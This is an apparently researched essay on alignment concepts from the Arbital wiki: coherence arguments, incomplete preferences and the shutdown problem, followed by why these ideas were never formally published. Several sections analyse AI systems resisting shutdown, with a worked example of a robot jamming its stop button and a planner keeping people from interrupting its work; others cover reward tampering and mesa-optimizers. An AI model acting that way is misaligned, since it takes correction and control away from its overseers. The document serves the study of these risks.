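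Yudkowsky's own examples avoid this problem by stipulating what the agent cares about. In one, a hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. Apart from complications with very large purchases, he can avoid such mistakes only if his choices put a consistent price on a life. This conclusion is substantive, but it depends on knowing that he wants to save lives.

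Shah disputed only the inference that an AI will have goals because it is intelligent. He agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expected an AI with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time. He treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed AI as a separate argument. He later said he was more inclined to expect goal-directed AI because reinforcement learning with neural networks looked more promising than when he wrote the post.

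Yudkowsky replied that the objection misses how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results, and a system that goes in circles gets worse results. In principle an AI could value circular trades above everything else, but training would remove that preference along with others that waste effort. This is a good reply for systems trained on results. It also supplies the premise Shah said was missing, a reason for the AI to care about outcomes at all. Once both sides accept that premise, they disagree mainly about whether the older argument already included it.

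An AI can also have preferences about its own actions, not only about outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a forum post, points out that a utility function can cover both. A trading program could value both making a profit and never lying to a customer. The post argues that such agents could in theory be as competitive as anyone likes, and that preferences about actions allow useful safety properties. Someone would still have to train those preferences into the AI.

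Grace objects to Shah on different grounds. She argues that coherence can matter by making some behaviors more likely than others, even if it rules none out, and that it applies to what happens inside an agent as well as to what observers see. In her example, an assistant buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function under which this sequence was ideal. But if the assistant actually wants to save the user money, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it.

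She expects changes like this to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that stops working against itself makes more progress in one direction. An assistant that values gym classes inconsistently is much more likely to settle on a fixed price for them than to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases.

Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure may not apply to systems that have no preferences their own choices could frustrate.

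### Preferences with gaps

AI safety writers cite theorems to support the claim that an agent will be liable to accept avoidable losses unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up those theorems and found that none supports the claim.

The best-known candidate, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument, also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and don't go in circles.

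An agent has *complete* preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose between two options may still do neither, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. He gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't.

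A robot with a gap in its preferences may seem easy to exploit. Suppose it has no preference between a cauldron of water and a cauldron of soup, even if one of them comes with a coin. It starts with water and a coin, and swaps both for soup. Then it swaps the soup for water without a coin, so it has lost the coin and gained nothing.

Thornley's robot avoids this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up water and a coin for soup, it refuses to trade the soup for plain water. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the water to the soup. Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences don't go in circles, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for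 all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so rejecting completeness weakens those arguments too.

Thornley is right about the theorems, and Yudkowsky half concedes the point in a footnote. It is less clear that advanced AI will have gaps. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a forum post sympathetic to the criticism, reports that Thornley struggled in the comments to give concrete examples of an agent with gaps, perhaps because it is hard to say how a gap would show up in behavior, beyond an insensitivity to small bonuses.

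John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more serious objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with gaps in its preferences is like a committee that acts only when all its members agree, and the members can often do better by making a deal. Suppose the two members, Ann and Bob, will receive one of two offers with equal probability. The first is worth +3 to Ann and −1 to Bob, and the second −1 to Ann and +3 to Bob. If each vetoes the offer that would hurt them, both get 0, but if they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. The deal amounts to a fixed rate of exchange between Ann's interests and Bob's, which fills part of the gap.

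Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, since it only stops the agent from choosing options worse than ones it has turned down. An agent that plans ahead could therefore have a reason to complete its preferences even though nobody can money-pump it. It would not have this reason if no deal benefits both sides, or if it has nothing like a numerical scale on each side of the gap.

### Using a gap to keep the off switch working

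Thornley has also proposed a practical use for incomplete preferences. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) suggests training AI to have preferences only between lives of the same length. If the AI will run for an hour, it prefers to accomplish as much as it can in that hour, but it has no preference between any one-hour life and any day-long one.

Suppose a robot collects coins, and jamming its stop button would cost it one coin.

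| | Coins if stopped early | Coins if stopped late | Chance of stopping late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Jam the button | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 |

An expected utility maximizer jams the button because jamming yields an average of 8.4 coins, compared with 7 for not jamming. Thornley's robot considers stopping early and stopping late separately. Jamming gives it 3 coins instead of 4 if it stops early and 9 instead of 10 if it stops late. Since jamming leaves it worse off in both cases, it doesn't jam the button, however much jamming would raise the chance of stopping late.

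Exact indifference wouldn't work as well. A robot that was indifferent between 4 coins early and 10 coins late would prefer 11 coins late to 4 early, and might then pay to delay being stopped. With a gap, the robot would still have no preference after such a bonus. But it would jam the button if doing so gained it a coin at each length. Like the designs by Holtman and Hudson, this proposal works only if tampering leaves the robot worse off.

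In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way of training such agents. Their agents collected coins in small gridworlds and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded an agent for the share of available coins it collected, given when it shut down, but reduced the reward if the agent kept choosing the same shutdown time. If each repeat cuts the reward by a tenth, for instance, an agent that has already chosen the later shutdown twice gets 81% of the usual reward for choosing it again. To get the most reward, an agent has to vary its shutdown time and collect coins efficiently each time.

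Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always chose the same length. Those trained by the new method chose among lengths nearly at random and still collected most of the coins they could reach. An agent with a gap would behave this way, but so would an indifferent agent that had learned to alternate. It matters more whether an agent would refuse to give up resources to avoid shutdown in situations unlike its training, and choosing at random in a gridworld is weak evidence that it would.

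The proposal still shows that the criticism of coherence can be useful. The 2015 corrigibility paper and most of its successors assumed expected utility and looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown. Thornley instead changed the theory of preference, allowing the agent's preferences to be incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is the obvious threat to this approach, because an agent that completed its preferences would come to have a preference about when it is shut down.

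### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether powerful AI needs to be an agent. Drexler describes a world of AI services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. One service translates documents, another designs circuits and another tests the designs. Some do AI research and produce better services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one system having plans for the world.

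The services together don't have to maximize anything, even if each one does. The companies in a city have no single utility function, for example, though each may consistently pursue profit. The coherence argument doesn't apply to a collection of services unless something pressures it to act as one agent.

Arbital's approach was closer to this idea than readers might expect. Yudkowsky's 2016 list of open problems was about a *task-based* AI, which carries out limited jobs for its operators instead of running the world on their behalf. Mild optimization and low impact were meant to keep those jobs limited. The disagreement is about whether a system can be good at difficult jobs and still be as harmless as a translation program.

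MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. To run a construction project for a year, for example, a system has to notice when a supplier fails, find another, and keep working toward a finished building whatever happens. It can do this without humanlike desires, as long as it keeps choosing actions that make finishing the building more likely, and those may include keeping people from interrupting the work.

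This argument doesn't depend on any coherence theorem. A planner can be persistent and resourceful while giving inconsistent answers to the Allais problem, as human builders show. The argument doesn't fully answer Drexler, since people could divide the year's work into short tasks and approve each one. But that would be slower, and developers have mostly trained general-purpose models to work as agents on increasingly long tasks instead. Drexler may have been right that services are possible, but his report is less accurate about what companies chose to build.

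### Reward and goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argued that researchers had misunderstood what reward does in training. Reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. When an action earns a high reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward. An AI trained with a reward function therefore need not want reward or whatever the function measures.

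Suppose a robot earns a reward each time a sensor reports a full cauldron. Early in training, it happens to try carrying buckets from the well, and the reward strengthens that habit. The trained robot may end up caring about full cauldrons or about carrying buckets, or it may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Tampering with the sensor would earn the highest possible reward, but the robot might never consider it, because it never tried it in training and so was never rewarded for it.

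Turner has since added a warning to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which he first presented attainable utility preservation. He warns that the post treats reward functions as though they specified an agent's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. If an agent computes each action's reward minus its impact penalty and chooses the action with the highest total, the penalty directly limits what it does. In a trained network, the same penalty only makes high-impact actions less likely to be reinforced. Whether the network avoids high impact in new situations depends on what it learned.

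The gridworld results remain valid, since those agents did choose actions by estimated score, but Turner no longer trusts generalizing from them to large neural networks. His objection applies to much of the research that followed Arbital, including other impact penalties and designs that correct the reward so that the agent accepts shutdown.

However, the argument doesn't show that trained networks lack goals. It leaves open which goals they acquire, a concern Hubinger and colleagues had already raised when they described mesa-optimizers. Hard tasks may also favor networks that plan. A robot with a fixed habit of fetching buckets fails when the well runs dry, but one that represents a full cauldron as its goal can look for a river. If training includes enough dry wells, it will reinforce the second kind of robot.

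Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects this to matter more over time. He thinks language models have been fairly safe so far partly because they learn most of what they know by predicting human text, which he considers safer than reinforcement learning. He also thinks many of the reasons for feeling good about current models apply less than they used to. Turner's argument and Byrnes's are compatible, because training can produce a determined planner without giving it the goal the designers wrote down.

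### What language models prefer

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another forum post, claims that neither people nor animals are coherent in the way described on Arbital, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce anything that is. Researchers can now test part of this by asking language models what they prefer.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did so in the preprint *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a sum of money to events affecting whole countries, and had models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question many times and in both orders, since models often choose whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, and checked how well those utilities predicted each model's other choices.

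More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a circle like wine, water and soup, compared with the quarter that would if a model chose by flipping coins. The utilities these models assigned to gambles also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results, as expected utility requires. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility about 60% of the time.

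Some of the preferences were alarming. The study estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, a preference that nobody had deliberately trained into it.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticized this kind of evidence. It found that in survey-style tests of language models' values, small changes in how a question was presented could greatly change the answers. In a case study of the comparisons between lives in different countries, the result depended heavily on forcing the model to pick a side, since the model often chose a neutral option when given one.

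This is close to Thornley's point that having to choose something doesn't give an agent a preference. A forced choice can't directly distinguish a slight preference from a gap. Adding small bonuses would be a better test, because a model with a gap between two outcomes should stay undecided when one of them improves a little. The utilities fit well, which suggests that large gaps aren't common among the 500 outcomes, but the forced format may have hidden some of them.

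The study weakens the claim that deep learning won't produce coherent preferences. It also partly answers Shah, because the preferences were about outcomes, not exact histories. But it offers little support for Arbital's explanation of *why* capable systems become coherent, since nobody had been money-pumping these models during training. They may have become more consistent because a better model of human writing keeps to one point of view. And a model that answers questions consistently won't necessarily act on those answers when carrying out a task.

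### Which concepts need the assumption

Arbital's concepts differ a good deal in how much they lose if advanced AI doesn't maximize expected utility.

| Concept | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Goodhart's curse | A search that picks the option with the highest estimate |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | A search among many similar plans, repeated after each patch |
| Optimization daemons | Strong optimization, and room for an optimizer among the possible solutions |
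| Low impact | A planner that takes its impact score into account |
| Mild optimization | Strong search for most of it, and expected utility for one argument |
| Shutdown problem | A goal about the future that being stopped would frustrate |
| Problem of fully updated deference | Expected utility for one step, and wrong hypotheses for the rest |
| Utility indifference | Numerical utilities for both of the agent's goals |

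The first three need no theory of preference. Someone who generates a thousand answers with a language model and keeps the one that a flawed grader scores highest will run into Goodhart's curse, whether or not the model has preferences. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* extends this point to a model that has no preferences or plans. If a user asks the model for code that will get them many paperclips, it could still write a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers. The danger in this case comes from how good the answer is rather than from any ambition in the model.

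The case for mild optimization depends partly on expected utility. The robot that keeps adding guards and spare cauldrons must care about tiny differences in probability, as an expected utility maximizer does. A robot that ignored differences below 1% would stop much sooner. But a wide enough search could still lead it to an extreme plan that exploits a flaw in its goal, so the main reason for wanting mildness remains.

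The shutdown problem arises only for an agent with a goal about the future, which Shah's twitching robot lacks. The agent's preferences don't have to be complete, since a determined planner could still try to prevent its shutdown even if it had no preference between a few of its options. Thornley's proposal requires the agent to lack a preference specifically between running for a longer time and a shorter one.

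The problem of fully updated deference relies on expected utility when the AI averages over its remaining hypotheses. An AI could instead act only when every hypothesis favored the same action. That would make it more cautious when its hypotheses disagreed, but wouldn't fully solve the problem. In Arbital's paperclips-and-staples example, under both hypotheses it is better to fill half the universe with each than to be switched off, so the cautious AI would also resist shutdown.

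Utility indifference depends the most on expected utility. Armstrong's bonus is the difference between the agent's expected scores on its two goals. If the agent has a preferential gap between filling cauldrons and shutting down safely, those scores have no common scale, so the bonus can't be calculated.

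## What did it cost not to publish these ideas formally?

Leaving these ideas on a wiki made them awkward to cite, and Yudkowsky lost credit because researchers often cited later papers instead. Some errors also stayed uncorrected, though they seem to have done little harm. It is less certain that formal papers would have reached many more readers, because MIRI had trouble persuading outside experts with the papers it did write.

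### Errors that nobody corrected

Arbital's pages misdescribe other people's work in at least two places, the definition of utility indifference and the claim that AIXI is interruptible. A referee who knew the literature would probably have caught both. Neither error seems to have spread, because Carey and Holtman got utility indifference from Armstrong's work and the 2015 corrigibility paper.

The gap in the coherence argument had wider effects. AI safety writers cited theorems that don't support the argument, and Thornley checked those theorems only in 2023. A referee might have asked much earlier which theorem was meant. However, forum users had been debating the argument since Shah's 2018 post, and few referees would have given it that much attention.

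A journal's editor chooses specialist referees, usually hides their names from the author, and can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with their objections. Forum commenters choose what to read, usually belong to the same community as the author, and can't require the author to change anything. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, the Alignment Forum's founders might have built a journal two decades earlier, but chose an online forum because they expected it to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

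A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* was less hopeful, predicting that reviews on the Forum would engage poorly with details because comments there already did. Examples from Arbital give some support to both views. Christiano's comment on nearest unblocked strategy led to a change, but the reader's correction about utility indifference didn't.

Formal papers aren't checked very thoroughly either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and the true share could be as high as 28%. It also looked only at checks beyond ordinary peer review. Even so, the formal process that Arbital pages missed was fairly imperfect. Carey's 2019 paper on quantilizers, for example, appeared with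 an abstract more favorable than its results.

### What reviewers thought of MIRI's papers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, arranged something close to a peer review of MIRI. MIRI picked five of what it considered its best recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed the written papers. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

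The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One paper, on software that produces proofs about itself, did impress its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

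MIRI had predicted this reaction. It thought reviewers would need much more discussion than they had time for and would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress. That may well be true of unfamiliar research, but this explanation gives an outsider no way to tell good work from bad.

The assessment suggests that formal papers wouldn't automatically have won respect for Arbital's ideas, since most of the reviewers were lukewarm even with definite results to judge. But the assessment wasn't about Arbital. Most of the five works concerned how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and Open Philanthropy didn't thoroughly review MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, which included impact measures and mild optimization.

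Open Philanthropy thought more highly of MIRI's informal work. It credited MIRI with being among the first to describe the value alignment problem in great detail, and its advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some funding for that. Arbital's pages are the same kind of contribution, since they describe problems without solving them. A year later, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

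### Credit

Some of the credit for Arbital's ideas went to later papers, such as the preprint on mesa-optimizers and the 2016 MIRI report that Google DeepMind cites for limited optimization. Turner quoted an Arbital page on a forum but left it out of his refereed paper.

Much of the credit that went to formal papers instead of Arbital was deserved, because the papers supplied proofs and definitions that Arbital lacked. Yudkowsky also kept some of the credit because he coauthored both the 2015 corrigibility paper and the 2016 report.

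Losing track of a source can also slow research. For example, if the 2016 report had cited Arbital's page about low impact, Krakovna's group might have tested relative reachability against more of the warnings on that page, such as butterfly effects.

### Readers outside the community

Researchers who look for AI safety work in scholarly databases won't find Arbital. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them from searches of two such databases. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and list this as a limitation.

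Some of MIRI's formal work did get into the review, though formal publication didn't guarantee inclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present the 2015 corrigibility paper as one of two representative papers on "undesirable behavior" by AI systems, chosen by citation count. They also cite the 2016 MIRI report and the 2019 preprint on mesa-optimizers. They don't cite Taylor's quantilizer paper, even though it appeared at a workshop of the same conference a year after the corrigibility paper.

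Formal publication would also have reached researchers in only a fairly small part of the field. Undesirable behavior was the least common of the eight kinds of risk in the review, and noisy or unusual data was the most common. Many researchers who work on AI safety in this broader sense would have had little use for a paper on nearest unblocked strategy.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, worry about nearly the opposite, that these ideas have spread too easily. They studied the community that grew up around existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members of this community meet on forums, advise one another on careers, write papers, enter prize competitions, and then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations. Ahmed and colleagues argue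 that outsiders need to understand how the community forms its beliefs because those beliefs increasingly influence decisions about AI.

This criticism concerns the community as a whole, but it fits Arbital's ideas, which spread mostly through people who had worked at MIRI. If ideas spread through jobs and friendships, outsiders may be affected by them without having had much chance to examine them. Papers would have given them that chance, although a public wiki gave them some of it.

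*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who recalls that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. He had warned on LessWrong that some established researchers dismiss its users as overconfident beginners because they make claims the researchers consider unsupported. One of the article's examples is the claim that AI systems will be rational agents, which is close to the assumption behind most of Arbital's pages.

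Such readers might have rejected the same claim in a paper. But referees would probably have made the author defend it, or at least say which conclusions depended on it. Several of Arbital's best-known warnings, such as Goodhart's curse, would have held up under that review.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to be associated with it. It didn't single out Arbital, but Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages there, and his heroin and cauldron stories would be unusual in a machine learning paper.

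### Citations that don't stay put

A reference should lead readers to the text the citing author read. Arbital's pages made this difficult because they had no publication dates and some changed titles. Papers that cite them therefore tend to leave out the year or give one that is hard to check.

The pages also moved, so references to arbital.com in older papers now depend on a redirect to LessWrong. LessWrong keeps a revision history, but readers still have to guess which revision the author saw. MIRI could have avoided nearly all of this by posting dated copies to arXiv, which preserves every version of a paper at a permanent address.

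Formally published work is sometimes cited incorrectly too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with the year of the 2016 report but the page numbers of the 2020 book chapter that reprinted it. A reader can still find the text in a few seconds, because it has four named authors and a fixed title.

### Why not write papers?

Speed is a common defense of unrefereed work, and a reasonable one for research on the newest models, but a weak one for Arbital. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Arbital's pages are about problems that Yudkowsky expected to arise years later, and researchers were still citing them in 2024, so a few months' delay would have made little difference. Writing papers would have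 taken time away from other things, though, and Yudkowsky was writing most of the pages himself.

The shortage of referees is a better defense. Open Philanthropy found few people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, and found only one outside reviewer for one of the papers. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so the verdict may have depended a good deal on who gave it. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, say that some alignment research still lacks suitable reviewers, which is one reason they are starting a journal. But some reviewers were available in 2015, since workshops had accepted the papers on corrigibility and quantilizers by the end of that year.

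A wiki also let Yudkowsky describe a problem without a result to report. Referees might have asked for a theorem or an experiment about nearest unblocked strategy, and he had neither. Even the new journal may be reluctant to publish such work. A reader who asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy was told that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on.

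But researchers could publish lists of problems in 2016, at least as preprints. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is essentially such a list, and both main papers on impact measures cite it. It tied its problems to machine learning systems that readers already knew, such as a cleaning robot, which probably made it easier to use than a page about a superintelligence. Arbital's writers could have done something similar, and partly did in the 2016 report.

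Krueger lists reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. The first reason describes MIRI in 2016 fairly well, but it is a poor reason to keep a general warning about AI from people who work elsewhere. A full-time alignment researcher who commented on *Publish or perish* reported having nothing to share that would suit a machine learning conference, and said the decision not to write peer-reviewed papers was "not even a close call".

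In November 2018 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced a policy of keeping most new research private unless there was a specific reason to release it. MIRI feared that its results might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without constantly asking whether they would be safe to share.

This policy doesn't explain why Arbital's ideas never became papers. Most of the pages were written before the policy existed, and anyone could already read them, so submitting them to a journal would have revealed nothing. The policy may help explain why MIRI didn't turn them into papers afterward. MIRI had also asked for secrecy at least once before the policy. During the 2016 review, it asked Open Philanthropy to keep a result on "logical induction" confidential, and partly for that reason no outside academic reviewed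 the result.

### Concepts with papers and concepts without

If the lack of papers held Arbital's ideas back, concepts that had their own papers should have done better. Mostly they did.

| Concept | Paper of its own | Later formal research |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Workshop paper, 2015 | Orseau and Armstrong, Carey, Holtman, Hudson and others cite the paper |
| Quantilizers | Workshop paper, announced in 2015 | Carey, Krakovna's group and others cite the paper |
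| Optimization daemons | None until the 2019 preprint | Researchers cite the preprint and use its term |
| Mild optimization | None, but a section of the 2016 report | DeepMind cites the report and uses another name |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | None | At least one refereed paper uses the term |
| Fully updated deference | None | Two refereed papers cite the Arbital page |

Six concepts are too few to settle the question, and they differ in other ways besides whether they had a paper, most of all in how easy they are to formalize. Taylor proved a bound for quantilizers, and the 2015 paper reduced the shutdown problem to a short list of requirements. To formalize nearest unblocked strategy, someone would need a way to measure how similar two plans are and to predict which plans an AI will think of as it becomes more capable. Nobody has done this. The same difficulty may explain both why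 the idea never got a paper and why later researchers didn't use it.

The people involved also differed, since Armstrong and Taylor were already writing papers on these topics and knew researchers elsewhere who were too. Authors may also have started with the ideas that seemed most promising, which might have spread even without papers.

Fully updated deference shows that an idea can get academic attention without a paper if it challenges a model that others are studying. But two papers is not many, given how closely the argument bears on Russell's research program. The argument might have had more influence if someone at MIRI had written it up in 2017 as a reply to the off-switch game. Carey wrote such a reply covering the part about wrong hypotheses, and later papers on assistance games cite it.

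Comparing the same idea before and after it had a paper removes some of these differences. Optimization daemons appeared in a handful of forum posts before 2019, and the idea became much better known after Hubinger and colleagues wrote about it. But they also changed its name and definition, and the field was growing quickly, so we can't attribute all of the added attention to the paper.

Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law is a cleaner case, since he posted it on LessWrong in December 2017 and the preprint with Manheim followed within months. Turning the post into a preprint took about a hundred extra hours. By Manheim's count, the preprint had seven citations in its first year and about fifty more by 2022. A forum post would probably have received far fewer. But two other preprints that Manheim helped produce from forum projects had no recorded citations after about a year, so the format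 alone doesn't attract readers.

Most of the successful documents had little or no refereeing. The 2016 report, *Concrete Problems* and the preprints on mesa-optimizers and Goodhart's law began to circulate without any, and the papers on corrigibility and quantilizers had only light review at a workshop. But they had named authors, dates, fixed texts and reference lists. The lack of such documents probably lost Arbital's ideas more citations than the lack of refereeing did.

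### What arXiv accepts now

For most of Arbital's life, the obvious compromise was to collect a few related pages into a preprint, but this has become harder. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had refereed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that papers without it would probably be rejected. HKUST Library quotes arXiv as explaining that language models have made papers fast and easy to write, especially those with no new research results.

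An Arbital page is usually an argument that a problem exists, without new results, so moderators would probably treat a paper based on one as a position paper. They might treat the 2016 report or *Concrete Problems* the same way, since both mainly describe open problems. Such work must now be refereed first, so the shortage of qualified referees is a bigger obstacle than it was in 2016. The rule doesn't affect papers with a theorem or an experiment, such as Taylor's.

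In October 2026, arXiv also limited how much each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions rose again in October, the first month under the limit, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

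Each person may submit two papers per calendar month. As theHigherGeometer (2026) explained on Mastodon, rejected papers count toward the limit, but papers that a coauthor submits don't. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

The 2025 rule is the real obstacle for this kind of work, rather than the pace of two submissions a month. At that pace, one person would need more than nine years to submit all 223 pages that Kirchner and colleagues counted on Arbital, but it wouldn't make sense to turn every page into a paper, and the main alignment concepts would fill only a few.

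MacKinlay and Riedel's journal is meant for research that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. They plan to pay and name reviewers, and to publish each accepted paper with a short guide in which the reviewers explain its contribution and weaknesses. They also want to use language models to flag errors that a machine can check. Victoria Krakovna is on the advisory board. They eventually aim to publish each paper within about a month of receiving it, which would answer much of the complaint about speed.
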